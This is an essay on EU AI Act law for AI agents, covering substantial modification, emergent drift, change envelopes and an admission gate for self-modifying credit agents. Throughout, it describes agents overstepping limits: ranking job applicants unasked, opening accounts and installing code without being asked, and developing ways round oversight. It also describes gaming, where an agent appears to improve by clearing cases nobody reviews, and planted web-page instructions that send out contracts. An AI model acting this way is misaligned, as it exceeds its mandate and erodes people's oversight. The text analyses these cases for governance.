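A plain summary of each CV is close to the database in the third row, because it lists the jobs, dates and qualifications and leaves the judgment to the reader. But any summary leaves things out, and one written with the vacancy in mind can easily become an evaluation. For example, "Six years in retail, two as a shift supervisor" is a description of what the CV contains, while "Solid retail background but limited leadership experience" is an assessment of the applicant, and a busy recruiter may not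 go on to read the CV itself.

CERRE considers an almost identical situation, in which HR employees rank candidates by hand but use a general-purpose assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare skills and experience systematically. CERRE finds it unclear whether this use is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the company a provider. It worries that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers, which would conflict with the aim of keeping the rules proportionate to the risk. The concern is reasonable, since few employers could carry out a conformity assessment on a chat tool.

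The exemption has a practical weakness here because it depends on a provider writing down why a task is only preparatory. The maker of the office assistant had no reason to do so, because it never intended the assistant for recruitment. The deployer has no such duty unless it becomes a provider, which happens only if the use is high-risk. It seems, then, that nobody has to record the judgment that the task is only preparatory. The staff could move from summaries to comparisons over a few months, and no document would show when the use became high-risk. CERRE asks for guidance on this kind of gradual change, in which the everyday habits of a deployer's staff alter the purpose without anyone deciding to change it.

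### When the agent ranks applicants unasked

Suppose instead that the manager asks the assistant to arrange interviews for a vacancy with 60 applications and eight interview slots. The assistant reads the applications, ranks them and drafts invitations to the top eight. The manager approves the eight emails, as the rules require, and never sees the other 52 applications.

The manager asked for interviews to be scheduled, a task the European Commission lists as exempt because it is purely logistical. Nobody asked for a ranking, and the maker may have excluded recruitment as a use in every document it published. Yet the applicants are in the same position as if the company had bought a ranking tool.

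CERRE argues that Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to this kind of case, because the purpose emerges from the agent's own behaviour and not from a deliberate choice to deploy it that way. The article is written for cases where someone modifies the purpose. Here the agent did so in effect, but the law cannot place duties on an agent. A modification is usually detected by comparing the system with its earlier conformity assessment, but a general-purpose system that was never high-risk has no such assessment. CERRE presents this as a stylised case and reports no real incident of it. However, agents obtained accounts unasked in the summer of 2026, which makes it plausible that an agent would take a step like this if it helped to finish the task.

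One could hold the deployer responsible because its request implied a selection. Sixty people cannot fit into eight slots, so the manager's goal already required choosing among them. This argument works when the need to choose is that obvious, but it works less well for a broad instruction such as "get the new shop ready to open", which might lead an agent to screen applicants, check a supplier's credit and draft a rota. If every goal includes all the purposes an agent might pursue to achieve it, a deployer cannot know what it is responsible for.

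Foreseeable misuse suggests that the provider is responsible. A company that sells an agent able to read files and plan its own steps can foresee that the agent will sometimes choose between people. But Article 9, which requires a risk-management system that takes foreseeable misuse into account, binds only providers of high-risk systems. The maker of an assistant outside that class has no such duty, however foreseeable the ranking was. "Misuse" is also an odd word here, because the manager used the assistant exactly as the instructions describe.

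Exclusions could be more effective if technical limits enforced them. The office assistant's harness might block it from attaching scores to named people, or make it stop and ask the manager to choose whenever there are more applicants than slots. Such a limit works regardless of who or what initiated the ranking, so it suits the emergent case better than any rule about intentions. But it could miss CVs that arrive in the chat, in an email or in a folder whose name doesn't identify them, and a filter that caught every comparison between people would also block harmless work. The Commission's draft calls for clear and consistent limits in the provider's materials but does not require technical enforcement. In a related setting, a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk changes to its system can avoid the duty to help a new provider, and CERRE asks the AI Office to explain what technical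 safeguards, if any, such an exclusion needs.

A stricter approach is to treat general-purpose agents as high-risk unless the provider has excluded high-risk uses, and the European Commission's draft comes close to this. Its advantage is that it makes someone responsible before release, so no one has to work out later who intended what. It would settle the interview case for an agent sold as suitable for everything, because the maker would already be the provider of a high-risk system. The drawback is that the assessment would have to cover credit scoring, exam marking and every other listed use that the provider had not excluded.

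Most providers would presumably avoid that by writing exclusions. Responsibility for deliberate high-risk use would then pass to deployers under Article 25(1)(c), which is reasonable enough when a company knowingly sets up a ranking tool. Exclusions would not solve the interview case, because a provider could exclude recruitment clearly, concretely and in all its materials, as the Commission wants, and still sell an agent that ranks applicants when it has eight interview slots to fill.

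## Substantial modification as the legal trigger for a new assessment

An ordinary office assistant may become high-risk for the first time when a manager starts using it to rank applicants. But an agent can also change after it has passed a conformity assessment as a high-risk system. Whether it then needs a new assessment depends mainly on whether the change is a "substantial modification" as defined in Article 3(23) of the AI Act.

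### The elements of the definition

Ferrario, who quotes the definition in full, calls substantial modification a legal "discontinuity condition", meaning the point at which one system ends and another begins. A change has this effect if all of the following are true:

- it is a change to an AI system;
- it happens after the system goes on the market or into service;
- the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment;
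- it affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A provider that covered a change in its original assessment therefore needs no new assessment when the change happens. The system must still meet the requirements, so predicting a security hole does not make it lawful.

It is unclear how much a system's purpose has to change for the change to be substantial. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that uses a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses it to decide internal promotions, that is a different use on the Act's list, and CERRE thinks one can assume such a shift is substantial. If the retailer starts to use it for every job it advertises, the listed use is the same but affects many more people, and CERRE asks for guidance on where the threshold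 lies.

The word "affects" is also vague, because it covers improvements as well as damage. Read literally, the definition might require a new assessment for an update that makes an agent more secure. CERRE notes that a substantial modification could even take a system out of the high-risk class.

*Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, appears to set a lower threshold than the definition. It calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Almost any tool that reads confidential data may affect an agent's cybersecurity. The definition requires an actual effect, and a court would probably give it more weight than the recital. But the provider has to test the changed agent to find out whether there is such an effect, and that testing is already a good part of a new assessment.

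Under Recital 128, a substantially modified system counts as a new AI system and should undergo a new conformity assessment. If the provider made the change, it carries out the assessment. If a deployer or another third party made the change and the system remains high-risk, that party becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(b). According to the European Commission's current text of Article 25, the original provider is then no longer the provider of "that specific AI system" but must help the new provider. Since the amendments of July 2026, this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

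According to Data Protection Report, substantial modification is generally not an option for off-the-shelf tools with a specific function. That seems right for a program that scores CVs and offers its customers few settings. An agent designed to accept new tools is much easier to modify, and its customers may not think of connecting a database as a modification.

### From product law to software updates

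The concept of substantial modification comes from EU product law. The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on the EU's product rules, has a test for software that Nannini and colleagues summarise in three conditions: the update changes the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not anticipate; the hazard has changed in nature or the level of risk has risen; and someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service. If all three hold, whoever made the change takes on the manufacturer's duties.

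The AI Act's definition leaves out two of these safeguards against over-assessment. It does not require the risk to rise or anyone to supply the product again. Leaving out the resupply requirement helps with agents, since an agent can change at a customer's office without any new delivery.

According to CERRE, the Blue Guide also allows updates and repairs to count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Even after a substantial modification, the Guide does not require the manufacturer to repeat tests or rewrite documents for unchanged aspects of the product.

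The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, has a similar definition. A change is substantial if it comes after the product goes on the market and either affects compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or modifies the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. Unlike the AI Act's definition, it has no separate condition that the change be unforeseen. The Commission's draft guidance brought foresight back in, because it distinguished routine updates from substantial ones by whether they introduce new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. CERRE lists some of the factors in that draft:

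- whether the update introduces new threat vectors;
- whether it enables new attack scenarios;
- whether it changes the likelihood or impact of risks the manufacturer had already identified.

These factors suit agents better than anything in the AI Act's own text because they concern what an attacker could do after the change. An attacker could do a great deal with an unattended route out of the company, but a page-numbering tool would be of no use to them.

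The European Commission issued its final guidance on 27 July 2026. Its announcement, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, describes the guidance as non-binding, with 67 practical examples, and lists substantial modification among the topics it clarifies. CERRE wrote in June, so its list is based on the draft, and the final wording may differ. CERRE recommends using the same method for the AI Act but not the same thresholds, because the AI Act's high-risk requirements also cover matters such as bias and human oversight.

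### Anticipated adaptation, continued learning and emergent drift

Nannini and colleagues apply Article 3(23) to agents by distinguishing three mechanisms of change.

**Anticipated adaptation** is change that the provider expected and assessed. An agent may choose a tool from a documented catalogue, pick up a pattern from the text in its current session, or retrieve documents to inform its answer. None of this changes the model's weights or the system's architecture. It is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it, and assessed its risks. Documenting a catalogue of 500 tools is therefore not enough if the provider tested only 12 of them.

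**Continued learning** means that the agent updates its weights after release, for example by training on its conversations with users. Nannini and colleagues say it may count as a substantial modification if the conformity assessment did not cover it. Article 43(4) exempts learning whose effects the provider determined in advance.

**Emergent drift** is the hardest to classify. Even if its weights stay the same, an agent may discover a way of using tools that its provider never anticipated, combine permitted tools to do something outside its documented uses, build up memory that slowly changes how it works, or develop ways round human oversight.

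The law firm Bristows, which adopts this scheme, warns that all three may look identical from the outside. For example, an agent that begins to approve more refunds may have read a new refund policy in today's session, trained on last month's conversations, or saved a memory that customers who get refunds leave good ratings. To tell these cases apart, the provider needs a record of the agent's tools, memory and permissions at each point in time.

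The scheme is useful, but it covers only changes in how the agent itself behaves or learns. It leaves out cases where a deployer connects a database, which may be the most common way for an agent to gain access to new data. Emergent drift is also a broad label, covering both sudden events, such as the discovery of a new trick, and slow ones. The law may have to treat these differently.

### If the office assistant is high-risk

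Suppose the maker sold the office assistant for recruitment as well as other office work, and the assistant passed a conformity assessment with its 12 tools and its rule that a person approves every email. The law would then treat the first four changes roughly as follows.

| Change | Foreseen in the assessment? | Effect on compliance | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: page-numbering tool | Yes, if the assessment covered the catalogue | None to speak of | No |
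| B: personnel database | Only if the assessment covered personnel records | Probably on data quality, bias and cybersecurity | Probably, if unforeseen |
| C: software package and script | The sandbox, yes; this package and script, probably not | Possibly on accuracy and cybersecurity | Unclear |
| D: file-conversion account | Probably not | Yes, on human oversight and cybersecurity | Very likely |

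Change A is a clear case of anticipated adaptation. Even if the provider had forgotten to document the tool, the change would not be a substantial modification, because numbering pages does not affect compliance with the high-risk requirements.

CERRE's retailer example is close to change B. The retailer feeds performance reviews and attendance records into the recruitment system, which was not trained or validated on such data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. CERRE thinks these changes, together with the new use for promotions, are likely to be substantial if the original assessment did not anticipate them. Change B is smaller because it gives the assistant the data but no new feature or purpose. If the assistant only looks up office phone numbers in the personnel database, the effect on compliance may be slight. But if it draws on sickness records when it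 assesses internal applicants, the provider's tests for bias no longer cover what it does.

Whether change C is a substantial modification depends on how specifically the provider had to foresee it. Anyone who gives an agent a code sandbox expects it to write code and may expect it to install packages, but such a general expectation is a weak basis for exempting the change from a new assessment. Shao and colleagues' agents accepted nearly all the malicious projects they were given when nobody told them to check, so a provider that permitted "any package" without testing how the assistant chooses packages has hardly assessed the risk. A provider that permitted only packages from a vetted list has a much better argument for an exemption. The script is a separate problem, because a tool written for one file format may give wrong results on another.

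The case for change D is the strongest. The Act requires human oversight that is effective while the system is in use, and the assessment relied on a person approving whatever left the company. Files now leave without that approval. The provider might reply that it had foreseen new accounts, since it built the assistant to request approval for them. But the change must have been foreseen in the conformity assessment, not only in the product's design, so the reply holds only if the assessment covered what an account would let the assistant do unattended.

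D has severe consequences for the deployer. A manager who approves a file-conversion account may make the company the provider of a high-risk AI system, and the company would then have to carry out a conformity assessment and prepare documentation. Article 3(23) contains no exception for a change that is reversed, even if the company closes the account the next morning. A sensible authority would presumably not demand a full assessment of a system that is back in its assessed state, but it might still ask which files had left the company.

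### If it is not high-risk

Suppose instead that the provider excluded recruitment and every other high-risk use, so the assistant never needed a conformity assessment. None of the four changes can then trigger a new one. Article 25(1)(b) applies only to systems that are already high-risk, and the definition of a substantial modification refers to an "initial conformity assessment", which this assistant never had. No required document would therefore show whether the provider foresaw the personnel database.

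CERRE recommends that the Commission address this gap in its guidance. The only comparable rule, Article 25(1)(c), covers new high-risk purposes, and changes A to D do not change the purpose. So the file-conversion account does not require a new assessment of an assistant that is not high-risk. It would very likely require one for a high-risk assistant, although the same confidential files leave by the same route in both cases.

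One policy argument for this difference is that lawmakers reserved the heavy duties for uses that can seriously harm people, while an office assistant that leaks the minutes of a budget meeting mostly harms its owner. The argument is weaker when the assistant leaks a customer's medical correspondence. Other laws, such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may then apply, but they do not provide the comparison with an assessed baseline that the AI Act provides for high-risk systems.

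The Cyber Resilience Act fills part of the gap. Nannini and colleagues observe that it covers standalone software, so it can apply to agents outside the high-risk class. Its main obligations start on 11 December 2027. An unattended route for confidential files looks very much like a new attack scenario, one of the factors in the draft guidance. But the guidance deals with software updates, and the maker did not ship change D as an update. Nannini and colleagues also point out that the Act deals with protecting systems from attack and cannot require an agent to be harmless to people in normal operation. They think the EU's general product safety rules probably leave out standalone software as well, so no law requires anyone to check such an agent for that kind of harm before sale.

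### The cost of assessing every new tool

If every new tool counts as a substantial modification of a high-risk agent, re-assessment never ends. Suppose a company connects one tool a week and a conformity assessment takes three months. By the time the first assessment is finished, the company will have connected about 13 more tools that the assessment doesn't cover. It could freeze the agent's tools during each assessment, but then it would lose much of the benefit of using an agent. It might also put off connecting a better malware scanner, since that would restart the process.

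CERRE argues that an expansive reading of "substantial modification" would discourage providers and deployers from improving their systems, and that routine changes should generally fall outside the definition. Security patches are the obvious example of such changes. Some of CERRE's member companies would save money under this rule, but the argument holds regardless.

If no new tool counts as a substantial modification, the risk can grow without triggering a new assessment. A web-page reader, a contracts archive and a file-conversion account may each look harmless, but together they let an outsider plant an instruction on a web page and receive the contracts. CERRE acknowledges that small updates could undermine the rules, and suggests periodic reviews of the updates' cumulative effect as a safeguard.

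The Blue Guide's rule against repeating unnecessary tests makes the first problem less serious, because an assessor can examine only what the new tool affects. This works well for a machine with a new safety guard but less well for an agent, since a new tool can interact with every tool already there. With 12 tools there are 66 possible pairs, and a thirteenth tool adds 12 more. Many of these pairs will be trivial, but someone has to work out which ones.

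I think the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because the definition in Article 3(23) is about effects on compliance, so "every tool" and "no tool" are both poor readings of it. An assessor can instead sort additions by what they let the agent read, change or send, and by whether a person still checks the result. The page-numbering tool then needs only a note in the file, while the conversion account needs a new assessment of oversight and cybersecurity. CERRE proposes something similar for the Commission's guidance, with criteria such as new functions that create new or heightened risks, and significant changes in performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. It would also add lists of changes that do and do not qualify, modelled on EU guidance for medical-device software, which combines examples with a flowchart.

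Official guidance on these judgments has been slow to arrive. *Article 96* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to develop guidelines on substantial modification, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission notice, lists them among its planned documents. CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026, and they do not appear to have been published by early October. The draft guidelines of May 2026 cover classification instead. The product-safety framework behind the concept is also under review, so guidelines written now may need revising.

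### When the agent changes itself

In Change C, the assistant installed the package and wrote the script without being asked. This raises a question that has rarely come up in product law: are these actions a change *to* the system, or just something the system did?

One can reasonably argue that the script is only something the system did, not a modification of the system. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for adaptation after release, so adaptation is part of what the provider sold. The assistant used its sandbox for its intended purpose. A script is an output, like a letter, and an assistant does not become a new system whenever it writes a letter.

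The text of the Act gives a better argument for the other side. Article 3(23) does not mention who makes the change. Recital 128 applies "whenever a change occurs", but exempts systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions, provided that the provider determined and assessed those changes in advance. This exemption would be pointless if automatic adaptation could never be a change to the system, so it seems that an agent can substantially modify itself.

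It is natural to count something an agent writes as a modification only if it changes what the agent can do later. The script in change C meets this criterion because the assistant keeps it and runs it again. A letter usually does not, but if the assistant archives it and copies its wording next month, the letter has some influence too, so the criterion has to allow for degrees.

Deciding who has to act is harder. Article 25(1)(b) transfers the provider's duties to a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that *makes* a substantial modification. An agent can't take on those duties, and if the deployer did not make the change either, the original provider remains responsible for a system that changed while someone else was using it, possibly without the provider's knowledge. One could instead treat the deployer as having made every change that its permissions allowed. That is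 fair enough for change D, which a manager approved. For change C, it would make a company the provider because it left on a sandbox that was already on when it bought the assistant.

A provider could reduce the uncertainty by making the assistant request approval before it keeps any new code. Each approval would have a date and a person responsible for it. But each request would interrupt the work, and a manager who sees 30 a day will probably stop reading them.

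### A gradual change has no obvious date

Changes A to D all happen at a definite time, but drift may not. Nannini and colleagues argue that the Blue Guide's software test was written for firmware updates and separate patches and fits a continuously adapting agent badly. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current rules. An agent can leave the range of behaviour its provider assessed without any update, and it is unclear whether anyone has "made available" a product that has stayed in the same office throughout.

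Article 3(23) avoids part of the problem because it requires no new supply. It still requires "a change", and a gradual process may consist of hundreds of changes, each too small to matter on its own. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests once it had saved strategies from three rounds of work. It would be hard to argue that its compliance was unaffected, but it would also be odd to single out one saved strategy as the modification and call all the earlier ones routine.

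A provider could set a threshold and treat the agent as modified when its refusal rate falls below, for example, 95%. The date of modification would be somewhat arbitrary, as many dates in law are, but that is better than having no date. The bigger problem is telling when the agent has crossed the threshold, because a language model's outputs vary from run to run and a worse score can be due to chance.

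Suppose an agent refuses 95 of 100 harmful test requests at release and 91 of 100 six months later. If its true refusal rate had not changed, a gap of at least four points would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. With 1,000 requests in each test and the same two rates, a gap that large would appear by chance only about once in 2,000 comparisons. The provider could then be confident that something had changed, but the test results would not identify what it was.

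This is why Nannini and colleagues want providers to treat an agent's state in use as a versioned part of the system. If the provider has saved the tools, memory and rules the agent had in March and September, it can run both versions on the same tests and look for the cause of the difference. They argue that without such records, nobody can distinguish drift from ordinary variation, and substantial modification becomes "unmeasurable by design".

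Better records would not solve everything. Nannini and colleagues cite Rath's work on multi-agent systems, which found that drift is measurable but does not progress at a steady rate. A provider that tests every quarter may therefore see three good results and then a very bad one. Replaying the March version of an agent in September is a good way to test its memory, but it does not reliably test outside services such as web search, because the saved version does not include them and they may have changed since March.

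### Whether the changed agent is the same system

An old philosophical problem underlies the legal definition. People disagree about whether a ship is still the same ship after a shipyard replaces its planks one by one. On a strict view, an object is the same only if it has the same parts, so an agent would become a different system, and need a new assessment, every time it added a tool.

Ferrario proposes a more permissive criterion, which builds on work by the philosophers Carrara and Vermaas. It identifies an AI system by three things: its function *F*, meaning what it is designed to do; its trustworthiness profile *P*, the list of commitments it should meet, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability; and its trustworthiness level *L*, a measure of how well it meets them. A system persists from time t₁ to time t₂ if and only if

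F(t₁) = F(t₂), P(t₁) = P(t₂) and L(t₁) = L(t₂).

In Ferrario's hospital triage example, the new fairness constraints and explanations changed *P*, and the overnight retraining probably reflected a drop in *L*. He concludes that the software stopped being the same system, unless the provider had determined these changes in advance and had defined *L* so that the drop in accuracy did not matter. This conclusion contradicts the provider's claim that nothing essential had changed.

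For the office assistant, the criterion gives sensible results at the extremes. The page-numbering tool changes none of the three quantities. The file-conversion account leaves *F* and *P* unchanged but lowers *L*, because the assistant now meets its commitments on oversight and security less well. Ferrario argues that the AI Act already works along these lines, with the intended purpose serving as *F* and the high-risk requirements as *P*, but that it lacks a precise measure of *L*. The Act also gives only a sufficient condition for a new system, so the absence of a substantial modification does not strictly prove that the old system persists.

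Using this for agents has two problems. Exact equality is too strict because any measured level will fluctuate, so a provider would have to choose a tolerance. Combining many commitments into one number can also hide a dangerous change. Suppose *L* is the average of the scores for accuracy and human oversight, and the assistant starts at 0.80 and 0.90. Change D lowers the oversight score to 0.75 while a model update raises accuracy to 0.95. The average is 0.85 before and after, so the assistant counts as the same system although its oversight has become much worse. Separate minimum scores for each commitment would catch this. Ferrario presents his framework as a conceptual aid, not a validated compliance procedure, so these are perhaps problems for whoever tries to turn it into such a procedure.

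Ferrario also finds no criterion in the Act for when two stand-alone high-risk systems count as the same at a given time. If 40 companies buy the office assistant, all 40 copies are the same on the first day. A year later, each has its own tools, memory and scripts, and files have leaked through one copy's account. The authorities have to decide whether a corrective measure for that copy should extend to the other 39. EU medical-device law has a rough equivalent of the missing criterion, under which a manufacturer can rely on another device's clinical data if it shows that the two are technically, biologically and clinically similar. For the 40 assistants, someone would have to compare their tools, permissions and memory, and the maker may not have that information.

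## Changes approved in advance

A provider can decide before release which later changes to an agent it will accept. The change envelope is the set of changes that the release assessment described, tested and accepted. As long as the agent stays inside its envelope, the original assessment still applies, and nobody has to argue about whether a new tool is a substantial modification.

### Article 43(4) and systems that "continue to learn"

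In EU law, the main basis for such an envelope is Article 43(4) of the AI Act. The European Commission's text of *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a high-risk system is substantially modified, even if it stays with the same deployer. For systems that "continue to learn" after release, changes to the system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced only paragraph 3 of Article 43, so this exception still stands.

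It is unclear whether the exception covers new tools, since a deployer that connects a personnel database to an agent has not taught the agent anything. CERRE's example of what the exception covers is "online learning", such as learning from users or from feedback in the operating environment. It lists added tools separately, as changes at the system level. On a narrow reading, the exception would cover a model that retrains itself overnight but not an agent that is given a new search tool.

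The wording of Article 43(4) could support a wider reading. "Continue to learn" describes the kind of system, while the changes that qualify are changes "to the high-risk AI system and its performance", which could include its tools. An agent that saves strategies to memory arguably learns, even though its weights stay fixed. But under this reading, whether a provider could approve a new tool in advance would, oddly, depend on whether the agent also had a memory.

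The question may matter less than it seems, because the definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. A planned tool could therefore escape re-assessment even if the agent never learns. But Article 43(4) would then add very little, and courts tend to assume that a provision has some purpose. The article may set a higher standard for learning systems, since "determined in advance and documented" is a stricter requirement than "foreseen". A cautious provider would describe its planned tools in the technical documentation, which should satisfy either standard.

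The provider must also choose how wide to make the envelope. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, because the scope of the first assessment determines how the burden of later assessments is divided between the provider and its customers. A wide envelope means the provider has more to test before release, but a deployer can then connect a tool the envelope covers without becoming the provider of a new system.

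The phrase "approved in advance" can also mislead readers about who approves the changes. Article 43 leaves the assessment of recruitment systems to their providers, so the maker of a recruitment agent would both set the range of allowed changes and approve it.

### Change plans for medical devices

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a medical device together with a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer sets out future changes and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. The agency issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on 18 August 2025, after an earlier version in December 2024 (Yoo, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025). Both versions recommend a plan with three parts: a description of the modifications,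 a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

The earlier version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains how the parts fit together. For a hypothetical program that looks for skin cancer in photographs, the description might state that the manufacturer will retrain the program to accept pictures from two more phone cameras, and specify how well it should then perform. The protocol would set out the data, the retraining method and the tests, with a pass mark fixed in advance, such as finding at least 95% of the cancers in 1,000 new pictures. The impact assessment would weigh the benefit of supporting more phones against the risk that the colours in their pictures will cause the program to make errors, and explain how the tests deal with that risk.

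A change can go ahead without a new submission only if the description includes it and the manufacturer follows the protocol. If the retrained program finds 93% of the cancers, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan, even though the retraining was on the list. The FDA treats a failure to follow the plan as a deviation, which would generally make the device illegal to sell and could lead to its seizure. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the current version has a flowchart and example scenarios, and explains when a change still needs a new submission.

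Some features of the US system would suit agents well. A plan can include updates that software applies without human review. The FDA recommends that labels disclose the plan and that public summaries describe the planned changes and tests, so a hospital can find out that its device may change. The system also guards against gradual drift. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan.

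However, these plans cover specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make. They offer little help with a tool that a customer connects or that did not exist when the manufacturer wrote the plan. An approved change can also cause problems elsewhere. In CERRE's hospital example, such a plan covered the update to the surgical risk score but did not protect the ward alarm that relied on the score.

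MDCG 2020-3, guidance on medical-device software from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, covers devices that still rely on certificates issued under older EU directives. According to CERRE, it combines a decision flowchart with examples of significant and non-significant software changes. A manufacturer can therefore classify a change it never predicted, which a change plan does not allow. A flowchart for agents could include questions about whether a new tool brings in outside text, reads confidential data or sends anything out. The answers would help decide which unplanned changes need a new assessment, while the envelope would cover the planned ones.

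### An admission gate for credit agents

An agent that changes itself needs a test that runs without waiting for the provider. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, an October 2026 preprint by Ravil Akhtyamov, proposes one for agents that help make lending decisions. The agent may rewrite its instructions, change how it calls tools, and replace one checking procedure with another from a fixed library, but may not retrain the model. Akhtyamov argues that a person can review these changes to the harness because each has a cause, a test result and a previous version to return to. An update to the model's weights does not break down into named changes like these.

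The simulated agent screens alerts about people who own part of a company and whose names match a source such as an official list or negative news coverage. At first, it should flag anyone with a relevant match and a stake of at least 25%. The supervisor then reinterprets the rule in one of three ways: raising the threshold, excluding some kinds of match, or requiring the stake to be measured along the whole chain of ownership. For example, someone who owns 50% of a holding company that owns 40% of a borrower has an effective stake of 20%. In all three cases, an agent that still follows the old rule flags too many people.

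The agent proposes repairs, and an admission gate tests each one on past cases before it takes effect. Let *n* be the number of past cases in which the error under repair could occur. Let *b* be the number of these that the current agent gets wrong and the changed agent gets right, and *c* the number for which the reverse is true. The estimated improvement is

g = (b − c) / n

and its estimated variance is

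v = (b + c) / n² − (b − c)² / n³.

The gate admits the change only if g − 1.96√v > 0 and the changed agent gets wrong no more than 0.5% of the cases it previously got right. The first condition requires an improvement that chance is unlikely to explain. The second limits how many new errors the agent can introduce while correcting others.

In one run, the agent proposed to stop counting official listings as matches. Among 4,561 cases that should have been cleared, this removed 287 false alarms and added 4, so *g* was 283/4,561, or 6.2%. The lower limit was 5.5%, and the change easily passed the first condition. But the gate rejected it because it would have made 864 of 6,696 previously correct cases (12.9%) wrong by letting through people who should be flagged. Later in the run, the gate admitted a procedure that cut false alarms by 26.3 percentage points by measuring the effective stake,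 and broke only 0.31% of the previously correct cases.

Akhtyamov ran the simulation 90 times with the gate and 90 times with a weaker check, which accepted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent work.

| | With the gate | With the weaker check |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Changes admitted | 144 | 550 |
| Admitted changes that increased errors on separate past cases | 0 | 309 |
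| Runs that ended with more than 10% of flags missed | 0 | 49 |

The weaker check failed because analysts reviewed every flag but only 5% of the cleared cases. They didn't see most of the cases the agent had wrongly cleared, so it could appear to improve by flagging fewer people. In one group of ten runs, it ended with almost no false alarms but missed an average of 79.7% of the people it should have flagged. A provider that monitors an agent only through complaints could make the same mistake.

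The gate has its own weaknesses. When it used past cases labelled under the old rule, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 instances of the exactly correct repair. A person therefore has to write the new rule before the agent can adapt to it. The 0.5% tolerance was also too strict for the largest changes to the ownership rule, and the agent failed to recover in half of those runs. With a 1% tolerance, it recovered in all ten, and the gate still admitted no harmful changes.

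Akhtyamov acknowledges limits to the results. Neither the agent nor the program that proposed changes was a language model, all the data were synthetic, and the library contained the right procedure from the start. Finding zero harmful admissions is also weak evidence, because the cases used for the gate and those used to check it came from the same history. The comparison with the weaker check is more informative. The design does not test for discrimination or protect against a model company updating its model while the harness stays the same. No supervisor has reviewed the work, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

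Akhtyamov connects the design to Article 43(4), arguing that a provider could write the permitted edits, the library and the gate's rule into its technical documentation. The envelope would then contain every version of the harness that the agent could reach. This seems a sensible way to meet the requirement that changes be determined in advance, but it depends on the wider reading of "continue to learn", because the weights never change.

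### An envelope for the office assistant

Suppose again that the office assistant is a high-risk system because its maker also sells it for recruitment. The maker might include an envelope like this in the conformity assessment:

| Part | Limit |
|---|---|
| Tool classes | Catalogue tools that format, chart or compare a file; packages from a vetted list and the assistant's own scripts, if they run in a sandbox with no network access |
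| Data | The four confidential sources recorded at release |
| Recipients | Nothing leaves the company until a person has approved that item |
| Spending | Every payment needs a person's approval, up to a total of €100 a month |
| Tests before admission | The assistant repeats 200 recorded tasks that it now gets right and may fail no more than one; it also reads 50 documents with planted instructions and may not break a limit in response to any of them |
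| Rollback | The harness keeps the previous version, can restore it within an hour, and can delete scripts and disable accounts |

The numbers are illustrative, but the provider would have to choose them carefully. One failure in 200 is the same 0.5% tolerance as in the credit simulation. A change that breaks 2% of tasks would still pass this test about 9% of the time, and one that breaks 1% would pass about 40% of the time. If the assistant proposes many changes, some bad ones will get through, so the provider might want a longer test or a limit on the number of attempts.

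| Change | Admitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A: page-numbering tool | Yes, if it passes the tests | It formats a file and sends nothing out |
| B: personnel database | No | It is a fifth confidential source |
| C: software package and script | Only if the package is on the vetted list and both pass the tests | They stay in the sandbox |
| D: file-conversion account | No | Files leave without a person approving each one |

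For change C, the envelope should also limit the script to the kind of file on which it passed its tests, because Shao and colleagues' tool for removing personal details failed on records it was not written for. Before the assistant uses its script on another format, the harness should run the tests again with files in that format.

Change D fails because the manager approved the account but not the files. The maker could redesign the connection so that the assistant asks before it sends each file. This would satisfy the limit on recipients, but file conversion by an outside service would still not be in a permitted tool class, and the converted files could come back with planted instructions in them. Rollback would not help much, because the harness can disable the account in a minute but cannot retrieve a contract that the service has already copied.

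A change outside the limits approved in advance is not automatically a substantial modification, but someone has to assess its effect on compliance before it is made. If the assistant is not high-risk, there is no conformity assessment in which to set those limits, though the maker could still build them into the harness or write them into its contracts.

### Whether limits on effects can replace a list of tools

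This envelope allows few tools, and some customers will want an agent that can choose from a public registry. An envelope wide enough for a whole registry would include tools that move money or publish text, and the provider could have tested only a fraction of the registry's tools. The assessment would stay valid whichever tools the agent connected, so customers could not use its validity to judge the risk.

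A provider could reply that it need not list the tools if it limits what any of them can do. Suppose the assistant finds an unknown page-numbering tool, and the harness runs it in a sandbox with no network access and only a copy of one document. If the sandbox works, the worst likely result is a spoiled copy. The provider can test the sandbox thoroughly once, and the result applies even to tools that nobody has written yet. The result also applies to combinations of tools, because two tools that cannot send data out separately cannot do so together.

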